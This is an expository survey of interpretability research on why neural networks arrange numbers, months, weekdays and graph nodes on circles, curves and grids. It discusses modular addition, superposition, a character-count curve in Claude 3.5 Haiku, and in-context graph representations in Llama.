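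Earlier studies looked for waves along the usual order of the numbers, found all frequencies present, and concluded that multiplication requires a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) arranges the numbers in their multiplicative order. The embedding then contains only a few frequencies, and the neurons group cleanly by frequency. The same numbers lie on differently ordered circles after training on addition and multiplication, so the order must come from the operation.

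### Features that change while the loss is flat

Circles can also develop while the training loss stays almost constant, unlike in the staircase account, where each new frequency comes with a drop in the loss. Nanda and colleagues found that most of their transformer's algorithm formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, when the training loss was low and flat. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came later, as weight decay (a penalty that continually shrinks the weights) removed the memorised solution. Without weight decay or a similar restriction, their networks did not generalise.

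Kumar and Sankaranarayanan show that the same can happen while the loss stays well above zero. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on 80% of the sums modulo 31, and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a period they had fixed in advance. During that period, every network answered all its training pairs correctly, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Yet accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

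During this period, the share of the hidden layer's variation that depends only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12. Even a maximum-margin network reaches only 0.4, because squaring cos x + cos y produces waves in x − y, 2x and 2y as well as in x + y. The hidden layer's features became useful before the network made good use of them. A new output layer, fitted to the training pairs alone, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 6,500, while the networks themselves took at least 9,600 updates.

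The loss can stay flat because, once all training answers are correct, it reflects only how confident the network is. The training method also contributed. Its update rules used a fixed step length, so the weights kept moving even when the loss provided only a weak signal. With a more conventional rule for their hidden layers, deeper networks still generalised, but their loss kept falling.

The paper also proves that features can improve while the loss stays flat, but only for specially constructed starting weights and very wide networks. The first theorem needs more than 500,000 neurons for p = 101, while the experiments used 512. The result shows that this kind of structure can develop without a drop in the loss. It doesn't refute the staircase account, which concerns networks that start from tiny weights and train on all pairs.

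### Which frequency appears first

The task-based and word-count explanations make different predictions about frequency. When p is prime, multiplying every number by the same constant s (not a multiple of p) renames the numbers without changing the task, because a + b = c modulo p exactly when sa + sb = sc modulo p.

Renaming turns a wave of frequency k into cos(2πk(sa)/p), which has frequency sk. When p is prime, a suitable s can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. With one-hot inputs and random starting weights, renaming the numbers doesn't change how training is likely to go, so every nonzero frequency must be equally likely to emerge, although chance will favour some in any given run.

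Word counts do not have this symmetry, because renaming the weekdays would separate Monday from Tuesday and change which days co-occur most. When co-occurrence falls with distance, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, as it does for the months.

Nanda and colleagues' results fit the prediction for the task. They trained the same transformer from five random starting points and obtained these frequencies:

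| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Frequency 1, which would place the numbers in their usual order, never appears. Of the 20 entries, 15 lie in the faster half of the range from 1 to 56. These counts are too small to establish a preference for fast waves, but they rule out a strong preference for slow ones.

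If a network learned the seven weekdays only from evenly distributed calendar sums, its strongest circle could equally well have frequency 1, 2 or 3. Only frequency 1 puts the days in calendar order. Researchers find this order in language models trained on text, so the symmetry of modular addition cannot by itself explain why frequency 1 is strongest in those models.

### When the frequencies are not interchangeable

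The argument depends on every number having the same status in the input, the data and the scoring of answers. Kunin and colleagues' experiment breaks the first condition because their list x contained some waves more strongly than others, and the network learned the strongest first. With one-hot inputs, all nonzero frequencies are equally strong, so their theory predicts single waves but not the order in which the network learns them.

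Uneven data can have a similar effect. People probably write about "two days after Monday" more often than "five days after Monday". Doubling every number would turn a step of one day into a step of two, which would change how often each sum appears. A scoring rule that penalized Tuesday less than Friday when the right answer is Monday would also distinguish slow waves from fast ones. Calendar order in a language model is therefore evidence against a purely symmetric task, but it does not rule out a role for calendar arithmetic.

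The months also differ because 12 is not prime. Multiplying by 2 would give January and July the same name, and only multiplying by 1, 5, 7 or 11 keeps all twelve names distinct. Frequencies 1 and 5 are still interchangeable, but neither is interchangeable with 2, 3, 4 or 6, which each place two or more months at the same point. A network trained on evenly distributed month sums could just as well put January between June and August as between December and February.

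The two explanations could also both apply in a language model. A layer that learned month arithmetic from word vectors would start from an uneven input, as in the experiment with p = 20, because the slowest wave is already the strongest in those vectors. In the theory of Kunin and colleagues, the strength of a wave is the square root of its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues measured for months in the text8 word embeddings would therefore give the once-a-year wave a growth rate about 3.5 times that of the twice-a-year wave.

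That figure is only an extrapolation, because the theorems don't cover this case. Both the margin result and the staircase account concern networks with one hidden layer, neurons that square their input, and a training set that contains every possible sum. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* describes theory for transformers as still lacking, even for modular addition. Training on ordinary text is further still from these assumptions, because calendar sums are rare in it and the vector for "January" also has to help predict many other words.

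## Does a curved arrangement save dimensions or weight?

In a language model, the vector for "January" shares its space with the vectors for thousands of other words. This crowding might explain why the twelve months form a circle, since storing them that way could take fewer dimensions or smaller weights.

### Overlap as noise

In a space with 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can be perpendicular to one another. If a network stores more than 1,000 features in that space (properties such as "the text contains the word December"), some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Elhage and colleagues made the idea influential with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied it in small autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it.

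If w_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its value, the autoencoder reconstructs the feature as

ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

where the sum runs over all the other features and b_i is a constant. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference from overlapping features. As *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* summarises the older expectation, interference between rare, unrelated features is noise. The network can reduce it by keeping the dot products small, and a negative constant followed by the ReLU removes most of the rest. This produces regular polytopes, which are evenly spaced figures such as pentagons, or pairs of features pointing in opposite directions.

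The features in such figures have no natural order. If five unrelated features form a pentagon, swapping any two of them changes nothing. Neighbouring months on a circle of twelve also have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and under this account a network should avoid that kind of overlap.

### Overlap that helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that interference can improve the reconstruction when features are correlated. As an idealised example, suppose every text has a season, and the value of each month's feature, measured from its average, follows a cosine wave that peaks at the text's season. A January text then has the value 1 for January, 0.87 for December and February, and −1 for July.

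These patterns fill only two dimensions. The best linear autoencoder with two dimensions places the months on a circle and gives each a vector of squared length 1/6. January's own value therefore contributes only 0.17 to its reconstruction, and the other eleven months contribute 0.83, of which July adds 0.17. July's value and its dot product with January are both negative, so the absence of July counts as evidence for January.

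The disadvantage appears when a month occurs without the months that usually accompany it. If the input is 1 for January and 0 for every other month, the reconstructed values are only 0.17 for January and 0.14 each for December and February.

The circle also keeps the weights small. In any projection onto m dimensions, the squared weights add up to m, which is 2 in this example. A network that reconstructs each feature from its own value needs vectors of about unit length, so its squared weights add up to roughly d, the number of features, which is 12 here. Weight decay therefore favours the projection. With real text, the projection introduces some error because the data only approximately fit into m dimensions.

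However, the circle is not the only compression with a weight of 2. A projection that kept only January and July would have the same weight. The saving in weight explains why a network might compress the months, but the correlations between the months make the circle the most accurate compression.

### From a circle to opposite pairs

The researchers tested this with artificial data representing the twelve months of the year. For each sample, they chose a point on the yearly cycle and switched each month on or off at random, with months near that point more likely to be on. They then trained autoencoders with 2 to 12 dimensions.

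Without a ReLU, the autoencoder always projected the data onto the leading principal components. With a ReLU, it formed the same circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged the months in opposite pairs, and at twelve it gave each month its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

The change at six makes sense because six axes have room for twelve features, one at each end of each axis. An active feature gives its opposite a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero. This works well if the two features rarely occur together. But the vectors now have roughly unit length, so their squared weights add up to about 12, twice the total for a projection onto six dimensions. Once the network had six dimensions, it learned this more accurate solution despite the extra weight.

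### The months in Wikipedia text

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* ran a test on real text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers removed very common words such as prepositions, kept the 10,000 most frequent of the remaining words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. An autoencoder with a ReLU and 1,000 dimensions learned vectors that placed the months around a circle.

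The circle was already in the data, since the principal components of the raw records for the twelve months showed it too. The autoencoder also hardly needed the ReLU to store the months. A linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98, even though no two months had perpendicular vectors.

The network placed seasonal words near the months they occur with, which helped it reconstruct those words. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reconstructed value was 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the unseen texts that contained "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction. In texts about December that did not mention Christmas, the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false signal for it. A network can therefore use overlap between related words and also suppress the errors that overlap causes.

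Many words relied more on the ReLU than the months did. In a version with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a looser test for linear decoding (an R² of at least 0.5), while another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

As the researchers added dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular to each other and no longer formed a circle. The first ten Roman numerals kept their order for longer. Clusters of related words, such as sports terms, were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but weight decay made them distinct again. This supports the argument about weight, although the researchers judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps and did not measure the month circle in this comparison.

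Whether extra dimensions remove a circle depends on what the network is trained to do. An autoencoder is trained to copy its input, so with enough dimensions it can store every month separately, and the circle disappears. Word embeddings are trained to match the co-occurrence table, so their circle remains even when they have dimensions to spare.

### Presence and value

Correlated inputs cannot explain the circles in modular addition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* therefore distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. These features don't need any particular arrangement, so any order among them comes from correlations in the data combined with limited capacity. A value-coding feature records a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, and a linear regression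 can read it. Two such values plotted against each other can form a map or a circle, even in a network with plenty of dimensions.

The researchers trained a small network to predict which of eight compass directions one American city lies in from another. The data contained no correlations between particular cities, yet a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. The network answered 98% of the questions correctly, 93% when the researchers kept only the directions in its internal representation that encoded the coordinates, and 22% when they removed those directions. In a network trained on modular addition, the corresponding figures were 100%, 94% and 3%.

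These maps and circles come from the calculation the network must perform. The distinction is harder to apply to the months in a language model. If their vectors form a circle, a linear probe can read the sine and cosine of the month, so the circle meets the definition of value coding whatever its origin. The researchers suggest checking whether the arrangement follows the co-occurrences in the data, but a match would not rule out calendar arithmetic as a second source.

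### Why a character count needs a curve

The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters is another example of value coding. In text with a fixed line width, the model needs the count to predict where a line will end, but its tokens don't include their length, so it has to calculate the count.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the count has to be represented on a curve because the vectors cannot be arbitrarily long. As with the years, a straight line could keep neighbouring values far enough apart only if some vectors were much longer than others. Language models also rescale their activations between layers, which removes most of the difference in length. The following table shows how far apart neighbouring positions can be in idealised arrangements if no vector is longer than 1. These distances are calculated, not measured in the model.

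| Arrangement of 150 positions | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the origin | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three equal circles with 1, 2 and 3 turns | 6 | 0.090 |
| Perpendicular directions | 150 | 1.41 |

Perpendicular directions separate the positions best, but they use 150 dimensions. They also make position 42 no more similar to 43 than to 140, which is a disadvantage when the count is uncertain. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained after the model's second layer had a typical error of about five characters.

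Combining circles also has a drawback, because similarity can rise again as positions get farther apart. In the six-dimensional example, the similarity between two positions falls to −0.44 when they are about 30 apart, rises to just above zero at 53, and then falls again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and found it in Haiku, where the similarity also turned negative and then positive again.

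Ringing also appears in a toy model with 150 vectors in a ring, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Keeping only the five strongest eigenvectors of the similarity table produces bands of positive and negative similarity on both sides of the diagonal. These five dimensions hold the constant pattern and the two slowest pairs of waves. Without the faster waves, the narrow peak of similarity broadens and develops ripples.

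Ringing also appeared when the positions were free to move. In a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled loop. In three dimensions, they formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, similar to the shapes that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

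### What storage alone does not explain

The way Haiku uses the curve suggests that efficient storage is only part of the explanation. To detect the end of a line, an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) compares the character count with the line width. A linear transformation slides one curve along itself until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A one-dimensional line does not allow this comparison, because the product of the two numbers keeps growing as they increase.

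Rotating each circle in a curve made of Fourier modes slides the curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the curves from their simulation generally cannot slide this way, so efficient packing produces ripples but not the regularity that the model uses. Haiku's curve is close to the Fourier version. Fourier components explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

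The second is that the model needs several attention heads to construct the curve that saves dimensions. Most heads in the first layer write along nearly straight lines, and only their sum is curved. Five of these heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

The number of dimensions varies with the range of values, as an account based on economy would predict. The count needed six components to capture 95% of its variance, while two components captured 92% of the variance for the number of characters remaining, which covered fewer than 40 values. However, a kernel that falls with distance would also give a shorter sequence fewer significant waves, so the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

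### A ring with room to spare

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, tested whether such shapes arise only when dimensions are scarce. They trained small networks to memorise graphs (nodes joined by edges), including a cycle of 15 nodes. Each training example had a node as input and one of its neighbours as the target, so no example linked nodes that were further apart.

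The network could store the edges in two ways. In a lookup table, each node u has an arbitrary vector φ(u), and a separate matrix W records which nodes are neighbours, so the score for a pair u and v is φ(u)ᵀWφ(v). In the geometric form, the node vectors themselves reflect the graph, and the score is roughly φ(u) · φ(v). The network's node vectors reflected the shape of the whole cycle, although 512 dimensions for 15 nodes left ample room for a lookup table. This happened even without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training).

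Some strong components of the result zigzagged, placing adjacent nodes far apart, so it was not a clean circle. In the table of edges for a cycle of 15 nodes, the slowest wave has an eigenvalue of 1.83 and the fastest, which zigzags, has −1.96. These are similar in size, so a network that can represent negative eigenvalues can be expected to learn both waves. Joining each node to itself adds 1 to every eigenvalue, which changes these two to 2.83 and −0.96. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added such edges, the zigzag largely disappeared.

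They also trained a simpler network without the middle matrix W, so it could not form an ordinary lookup table. This network had 100 dimensions, but its vectors for the cycle used only two.

### Why the network does not just use a lookup table

The larger network could learn a lookup table quickly. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors, it memorised the edges in two training steps, while the geometry took 100 steps or more. They also argue that the two solutions have similar total squared weights on a cycle, because the total grows with the number of edges for a lookup table and with the number of nodes for a geometric solution, and a cycle has equal numbers of both.

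This argument compares bounds, not exact values, but a direct calculation for the 15-node cycle gives a similar result. Suppose a node's neighbours must score at least 1 higher than any other node, ignoring the score the node gives itself. If the weights are divided between the node vectors and W to make the sum of their squares as small as possible, that sum is about 37 for a flat ring and 36 for a simple lookup table, so the ring saves dimensions but not weight.

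For the simpler network, the paper offers a partial explanation based on training. At the start, the vectors are random and nearly perpendicular, and each update shrinks every wave across the graph. On the 15-node cycle, the fastest wave initially shrinks about 23 times as quickly as the slowest. As the vectors of neighbouring nodes become more similar, the network's predictions improve and the slow waves stop shrinking. The slow waves therefore remain after the fast ones have almost vanished, and on a cycle they form a ring. The proof is informal and does not cover networks with a middle layer, where the lookup table is an alternative solution.

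Whether those networks learn a geometric arrangement depends on their starting weights. With large random node vectors, a low learning rate and no weight decay, the same network learned a pure lookup table with nearly perpendicular vectors. Stronger weight decay or a higher learning rate restored the geometry. The large vectors had a squared length of about 512, compared with 0.2 for the usual small ones, so they were probably easy to tell apart from the start and hardly needed to change direction. Weight decay probably restores the geometry by shrinking their random part, which leaves the learned part more visible. Pressure to keep weights small can therefore produce a geometric solution, but the runs with small starting weights produced one without it.

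### Selecting and preserving a shape

Saving dimensions or weight does not determine which items are neighbours in any of these experiments. The order of the months comes from correlations in the text, the order in the graph comes from its edges, and the researchers fixed the order of the simulated points in advance. Without such information, compression might still produce evenly spaced points, but it could not put February next to January.

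The curve bends because the length of the vectors is limited, not because there are too few dimensions. In the simulation by Gurnee and colleagues, adding dimensions made the curve bend more, and their toy ring was more sharply curved in 150 dimensions than in five. Limiting the dimensions removes the faster waves and leaves a smoother curve with ringing.

The need to save dimensions or weight is therefore a better explanation for which parts of a shape remain than for where the shape comes from. It can lead a network to keep the slow waves when there isn't room for all the waves, though the graph experiments show that training can also select the slow ones without a shortage. It can also preserve a circle that a network would otherwise lose. The clearest evidence for this comes from the autoencoders, whose month circle disappeared as they became wider.

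It is less certain that the month circle in a large language model also depends on saving dimensions or weight. The model has to treat "March" and "April" alike in most sentences but distinguish them in others, so its task resembles both matching co-occurrences and copying inputs. The autoencoder results suggest that the circle might fade in a sufficiently wide model, while the graph results suggest that it might not. Varying the width of a language model trained to predict ordinary text would help decide between these possibilities, but none of the three studies did this.

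## How can a prompt alone arrange words into a ring or a grid?

A prompt can arrange a language model's activations into a shape that was not in the model's training text. The words "apple", "sand" and "opera" have no natural order, but if a prompt lists such words in an order that follows a grid, the model's activations for them can form that grid. This differs from the networks that stored a cycle of nodes in their weights, because here the weights stay fixed while the model reads. Researchers disagree about which operation inside the model turns the prompt's information about the grid into a shape.

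### Tracing a hidden graph

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words at random on a 4 by 4 grid and joined each word to the ones directly beside, above and below it. They took a random walk, moving from each word to a randomly chosen neighbour and listing each word they reached. The prompt was only this list, with no description of the grid. For a ring of 10 words, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead. They also used a hexagonal lattice of 30 words.

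The researchers gave these prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens. With enough context, the first two principal components at layer 26 showed the grid, somewhat squeezed at its edges. The words' ordinary meanings still influenced the early layers. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. Four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

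To measure the fit, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of words joined in the graph:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours lie close together. It would also fall if all the vectors became more alike, so the researchers repeated the measurement after rescaling the vectors to a fixed variance. The results were similar but noisier.

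Park and colleagues also measured accuracy, the total probability that the model assigned to valid next words. As the prompt grew longer, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. The timing fits this conclusion, but it would also fit two separate processes, one needing less context than the other.

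### Why low energy produces slow waves

The energy has a trivial minimum of zero, which the model could reach by giving every word the same vector. Subtracting the average vector and requiring the resulting vectors to keep a certain size excludes this solution. The problem is then to spread the words out while keeping neighbours close.

On a ring of n words, consider a wave that completes k cycles on its way round, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. Counting each pair of neighbours once, its energy is

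2 − 2cos(2πk/n)

The slowest wave has the lowest energy because it changes least from one word to the next. On a ring, its sine and cosine together trace a circle, as with the months. On a grid, the two slowest waves run along the two sides, so plotting them against each other gives a slightly distorted grid.

Park and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the vectors minimise the energy while keeping at least a given size along each of several perpendicular directions, their principal components are the slowest waves of the graph, starting with the first one that isn't constant. In Llama, the principal components matched these waves closely for the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.95, and less closely for the hexagonal lattice, at about 0.75.

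The condition on size matters because the sine and the cosine have the same energy. A circle therefore has the same energy as an ellipse of the same total variance, or even a ring flattened onto a line. Low energy explains why the waves are slow, but something else has to give them similar strengths. The theorem also assumes that the energy is minimised, without identifying anything in the model that minimises it.

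Park and colleagues suggest a link with percolation, the study of how separate pieces join up as connections are added. Early in a prompt, the neighbour pairs may leave the graph in several disconnected pieces. Vectors that only label the pieces then have zero energy but don't describe the shape of each piece. A map can appear only once most of the words are connected. Consistent with this idea, larger grids needed more context before accuracy rose steeply. The researchers call the analogy loose because percolation theory makes precise predictions only for much larger graphs than theirs.

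### What repeated averaging does

Averaging can lower the energy without any explicit minimisation. Take a ring of 10 words and replace each word's vector with an equal mixture of itself and the mean of its two neighbours. By the same trigonometric identity that made waves the eigenvectors for the months, this multiplies a wave with k cycles by

½(1 + cos(2πk/10))

| Cycles round the ring (k) | Energy | Factor per round | Strength left after five rounds |
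|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.905 | 0.605 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.655 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 0.345 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 0.095 | less than 0.001 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

If all the waves start equally strong, the first is about five times as strong as the second after five rounds of averaging. Its share of the variance rises from 22% to about 60% after one round and 96% after five. The sine and cosine of each frequency shrink by the same factor, so if they start equal, they stay equal and form a circle. Averaging therefore explains the equal strengths, which are a necessary assumption in the energy argument.

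For the months, a similar preference for slow waves came from co-occurrence counts over a whole corpus, whereas here the neighbours come from a single prompt. This process cannot have produced the month circle in Gemma, because Karkada and colleagues found that circle with prompts that each named only one month.

### Convergence over context and layers

In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) propose that attention does the averaging. They assume each layer's attention is a mixture of four patterns: from any word, it can go to earlier occurrences of the same word, to the word's neighbours in the graph, to all words in proportion to their frequency, or to the first token of the prompt. The last two patterns add the same vector to every word, so subtracting the average removes their effect. This leaves a mixture of each word with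 itself and its neighbours, as in the ring example.

Their argument has two parts. The first is that a word's activations within one layer differ between occurrences but, under the theory's assumptions, approach a single vector as the prompt grows. At position k, the remaining difference is at most a constant divided by √k. Attention then replaces each of these vectors with an average weighted by how often the neighbours occur.

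The second part concerns layers. Each further layer averages again, so the fast waves fade relative to the slow ones. In the limit of a very long prompt and very many layers, only the leading eigenvectors of the following matrix remain:

M = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W_xy = A_xy π_x π_y

Here π_x is the frequency of word x in the walk, and D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The network's nonlinear parts can transform the vectors between rounds, as long as they do not amplify the fast waves enough to undo the averaging.

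This explains two details that energy minimisation does not. A random walk visits a central word on the grid twice as often as a corner word, so the model averages over an unevenly weighted graph. Yang and colleagues show that the eigenvectors of M reproduce the squeezed edges of Llama's grid better than those of the unweighted graph. The energy also falls without reaching zero, because the slow waves persist and have some energy. In Llama, the energy of the two slowest waves increased across the layers while the total fell.

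The theory also predicts that occasional errors in the prompt do little harm. When the researchers sent the walk to a random word 1% of the time, the model's own predictions eventually contained almost no invalid steps. A model that only counted which words had followed the current one would probably pass this test too, since each error is rare compared with the valid steps.

Yang and colleagues assume the attention patterns rather than deriving them from training. In Llama, more than 72% of the attention went to the same word, its neighbours or the first token. The theorems also require the model to spread its attention among the neighbours roughly in proportion to their frequency, which that figure does not measure.

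### Copying the next word

A simpler mechanism can solve the prediction task without a map. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that complete repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, these heads predict B when A appears again. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying one of those words always gives a valid answer.

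Park and colleagues considered this possibility and compared Llama with an idealised copier that answers perfectly once it has seen the current word before. If words occur at random, the copier's expected accuracy after l tokens on a graph with n nodes is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

On a ring of 50 words, this gives 64% after 50 tokens and 95% after 150. The researchers also tried a copier that needs to see each word twice. On both the 50-word ring and a grid of 25 words, Llama's curve rose slowly at first and then more steeply, and neither copier's curve matched it. The researchers took the mismatch as evidence for a more interesting mechanism than copying.

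But a real model may copy imperfectly, or only after several repetitions. On hexagonal lattices, Llama was generally less accurate than the idealised copier, which makes it hard to argue that Llama was doing something better than copying. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the grid task with smaller models and uses such baselines only to mark when copying becomes possible.

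Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying explains the accuracy and produces the grid as a by-product. In the copying circuit, previous-token heads first add information about the preceding word to each word's vector. Induction heads then find earlier words whose preceding word matches the current one, and copy them.

The first stage would also create the geometry. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so each activation for "apple" contains some information about a neighbour. Averaging these activations over many occurrences gives a vector for "apple" mixed with the average of its neighbours' vectors. To test whether this would be enough, Arditi gave 16 words random vectors with 4,096 dimensions and added to each the mean of its neighbours' vectors. After this one step, the first two principal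 components showed a clear grid. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so all the waves start with similar strengths, as in the ring example.

Arditi then switched off attention heads in Llama by setting their output to zero:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy at the end of the prompt | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
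| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still present |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

The induction heads were therefore important for accuracy but not for the grid, while the previous-token heads were important for both. This is good evidence that mixing each word's activation with that of the preceding word helps create the shape. Activations for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words, which also supports this.

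Arditi's account and Yang and colleagues' theory both derive the shape from averaging over neighbours in the prompt. Arditi considers a single step that mixes each word with the one immediately before it, whereas Yang and colleagues let attention reach neighbours anywhere in the earlier text and repeat the process over many layers. This gradual process may help explain why the grid becomes visible only after many tokens. Arditi acknowledges that a single step of mixing does not explain the delay, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

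### Is the grid only a by-product?

Even if averaging creates the grid, the model could still use it. Park and colleagues tested this by replacing the current word's coordinates on the first two principal components with those of another word. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the change. Replacing the coordinates on three components raised this to 77%. On the grid, the figure was 17% without the change, 57% with two components replaced and 68% with three.

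Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, instead removed the three dimensions that best captured the grid. This reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. Removing the grid dimensions and also switching off the two strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy further than either change alone, so the two losses were largely separate. Ransome concludes that the geometry accounts for part of the model's performance.

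These experiments show that the model uses information in those dimensions, but not that it uses the arrangement as a map. The same coordinates help distinguish the words, which the model would also have to do if it were only copying what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Moving "apple" to the position of "sand" may just make the model copy what followed "sand". Random dimensions are a weak control because they contain very little information about any of the words. A stronger control would remove dimensions that distinguish the words equally well but are unrelated to the grid.

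Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to distinguish the two accounts by alternating walks on a grid with walks on a ring in one prompt. When both graphs used the same 16 words and contributed equally, plots of Llama's activations showed the grid and the ring in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying alone would have produced one blended shape, and conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure operate together. However, they judged the shapes from plots and had not yet measured how well the subspaces match the waves of each graph. In a related test on the ring, normalised energy rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, instead of falling.

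They also took the final activation from a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. At layer 30, this switched the model's predictions almost completely from the ring's neighbours to the grid's. The model even favoured neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown next to that word. But the grid prompt had probably shown those pairs, and an activation two layers from the output may already contain the copied answer. Adding a "grid minus ring" direction, calculated from other prompts, produced about 45% of the full effect. This is better evidence for a signal about the type of graph, although Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that the direction had much less effect on particular unseen pairs.

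### Tasks that copying cannot solve

The accounts are easier to tell apart when the right answer never follows the query word in the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) used such a task. Each prompt contained a random walk on a grid, followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. A map of the grid would let it do this, but copying a neighbour would not.

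The researchers tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, all of which had formed representations that matched the graphs. On the 4 by 4 grid, the models reached only about 40% accuracy, both for this rule and for a simpler one that moved one place down. For the simpler rule, choosing a neighbour at random would score 33%. The two-place rule divides the 16 words into eight pairs, and the prompt gave six of them as examples. That left only three possible answers for the query word, so guessing among them would also score 33%.

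When the researchers explicitly gave the models every word's coordinates, some scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' representations also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, so the models had apparently not carried the grid over to the examples, where they needed it.

A smaller change, moving the walk, also hurt the models' predictions. They reliably predicted valid next words when the walk was at the start of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message, although only a few formatting tokens separated it from the reply and the representations matched the graph equally well. Lepori and colleagues therefore call these representations largely inert, meaning that a researcher can read them but the model does not use them for the task.

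Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better on words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, so the result may not hold for newer models. When given explicit coordinates, the two Gemini models the researchers tested solved the grid task almost perfectly.

### Putting the weekdays in a new order

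The words in these experiments had no strong order of their own. To test words that do, Park and colleagues arranged the seven weekdays in a ring in shuffled order and gave Llama random pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the ordinary week still formed a ring in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. As the prompt grew, the energy fell only in the third and fourth components. The model followed the ordinary week at first and the new order later, so the components with the most variance did not determine its predictions.

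The circle for the ordinary week survives, which averaging does not easily explain. If the new ring joined days that are two apart in the ordinary week, a round of equal averaging would keep 81% of the new circle's strength but only 39% of the old one's, so the old circle should soon disappear. It could survive if it starts much stronger or if each layer mixes in only a little of each day's neighbours. Yang and colleagues note that residual connections slow the convergence.

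The new ring's appearance in the third and fourth components also needs a control. The learned representation of the week may already contain smaller circles, such as one that goes around twice a week and so puts Monday between Thursday and Friday. If the shuffled order resembled this one, the third and fourth components could show a ring even without the prompt's pairs. The fall in energy suggests that the prompt did contribute, but a plot of the same days without the pairs would show how much.

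A stated rule can have a stronger effect than examples. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that a new order of the days was the only valid one, then mentioned or asked about individual days. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and compared the distances between days with those on two rings, one for the new order and one for the ordinary week. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the ordinary week. Months and clock hours gave similar results. Among the smaller models, Qwen 9B kept the ordinary week and Llama 3.1 8B did not form the new ring.

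This does not contradict the earlier experiment, because Park and colleagues averaged the activations at the words themselves. In the Gemma model, the activation at the name of the day still followed the ordinary week, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. Part of the new geometry could reflect the answer the model is about to give, since some prompts asked for the next day. But the order also appeared when a prompt only mentioned a day or told a short story about it.

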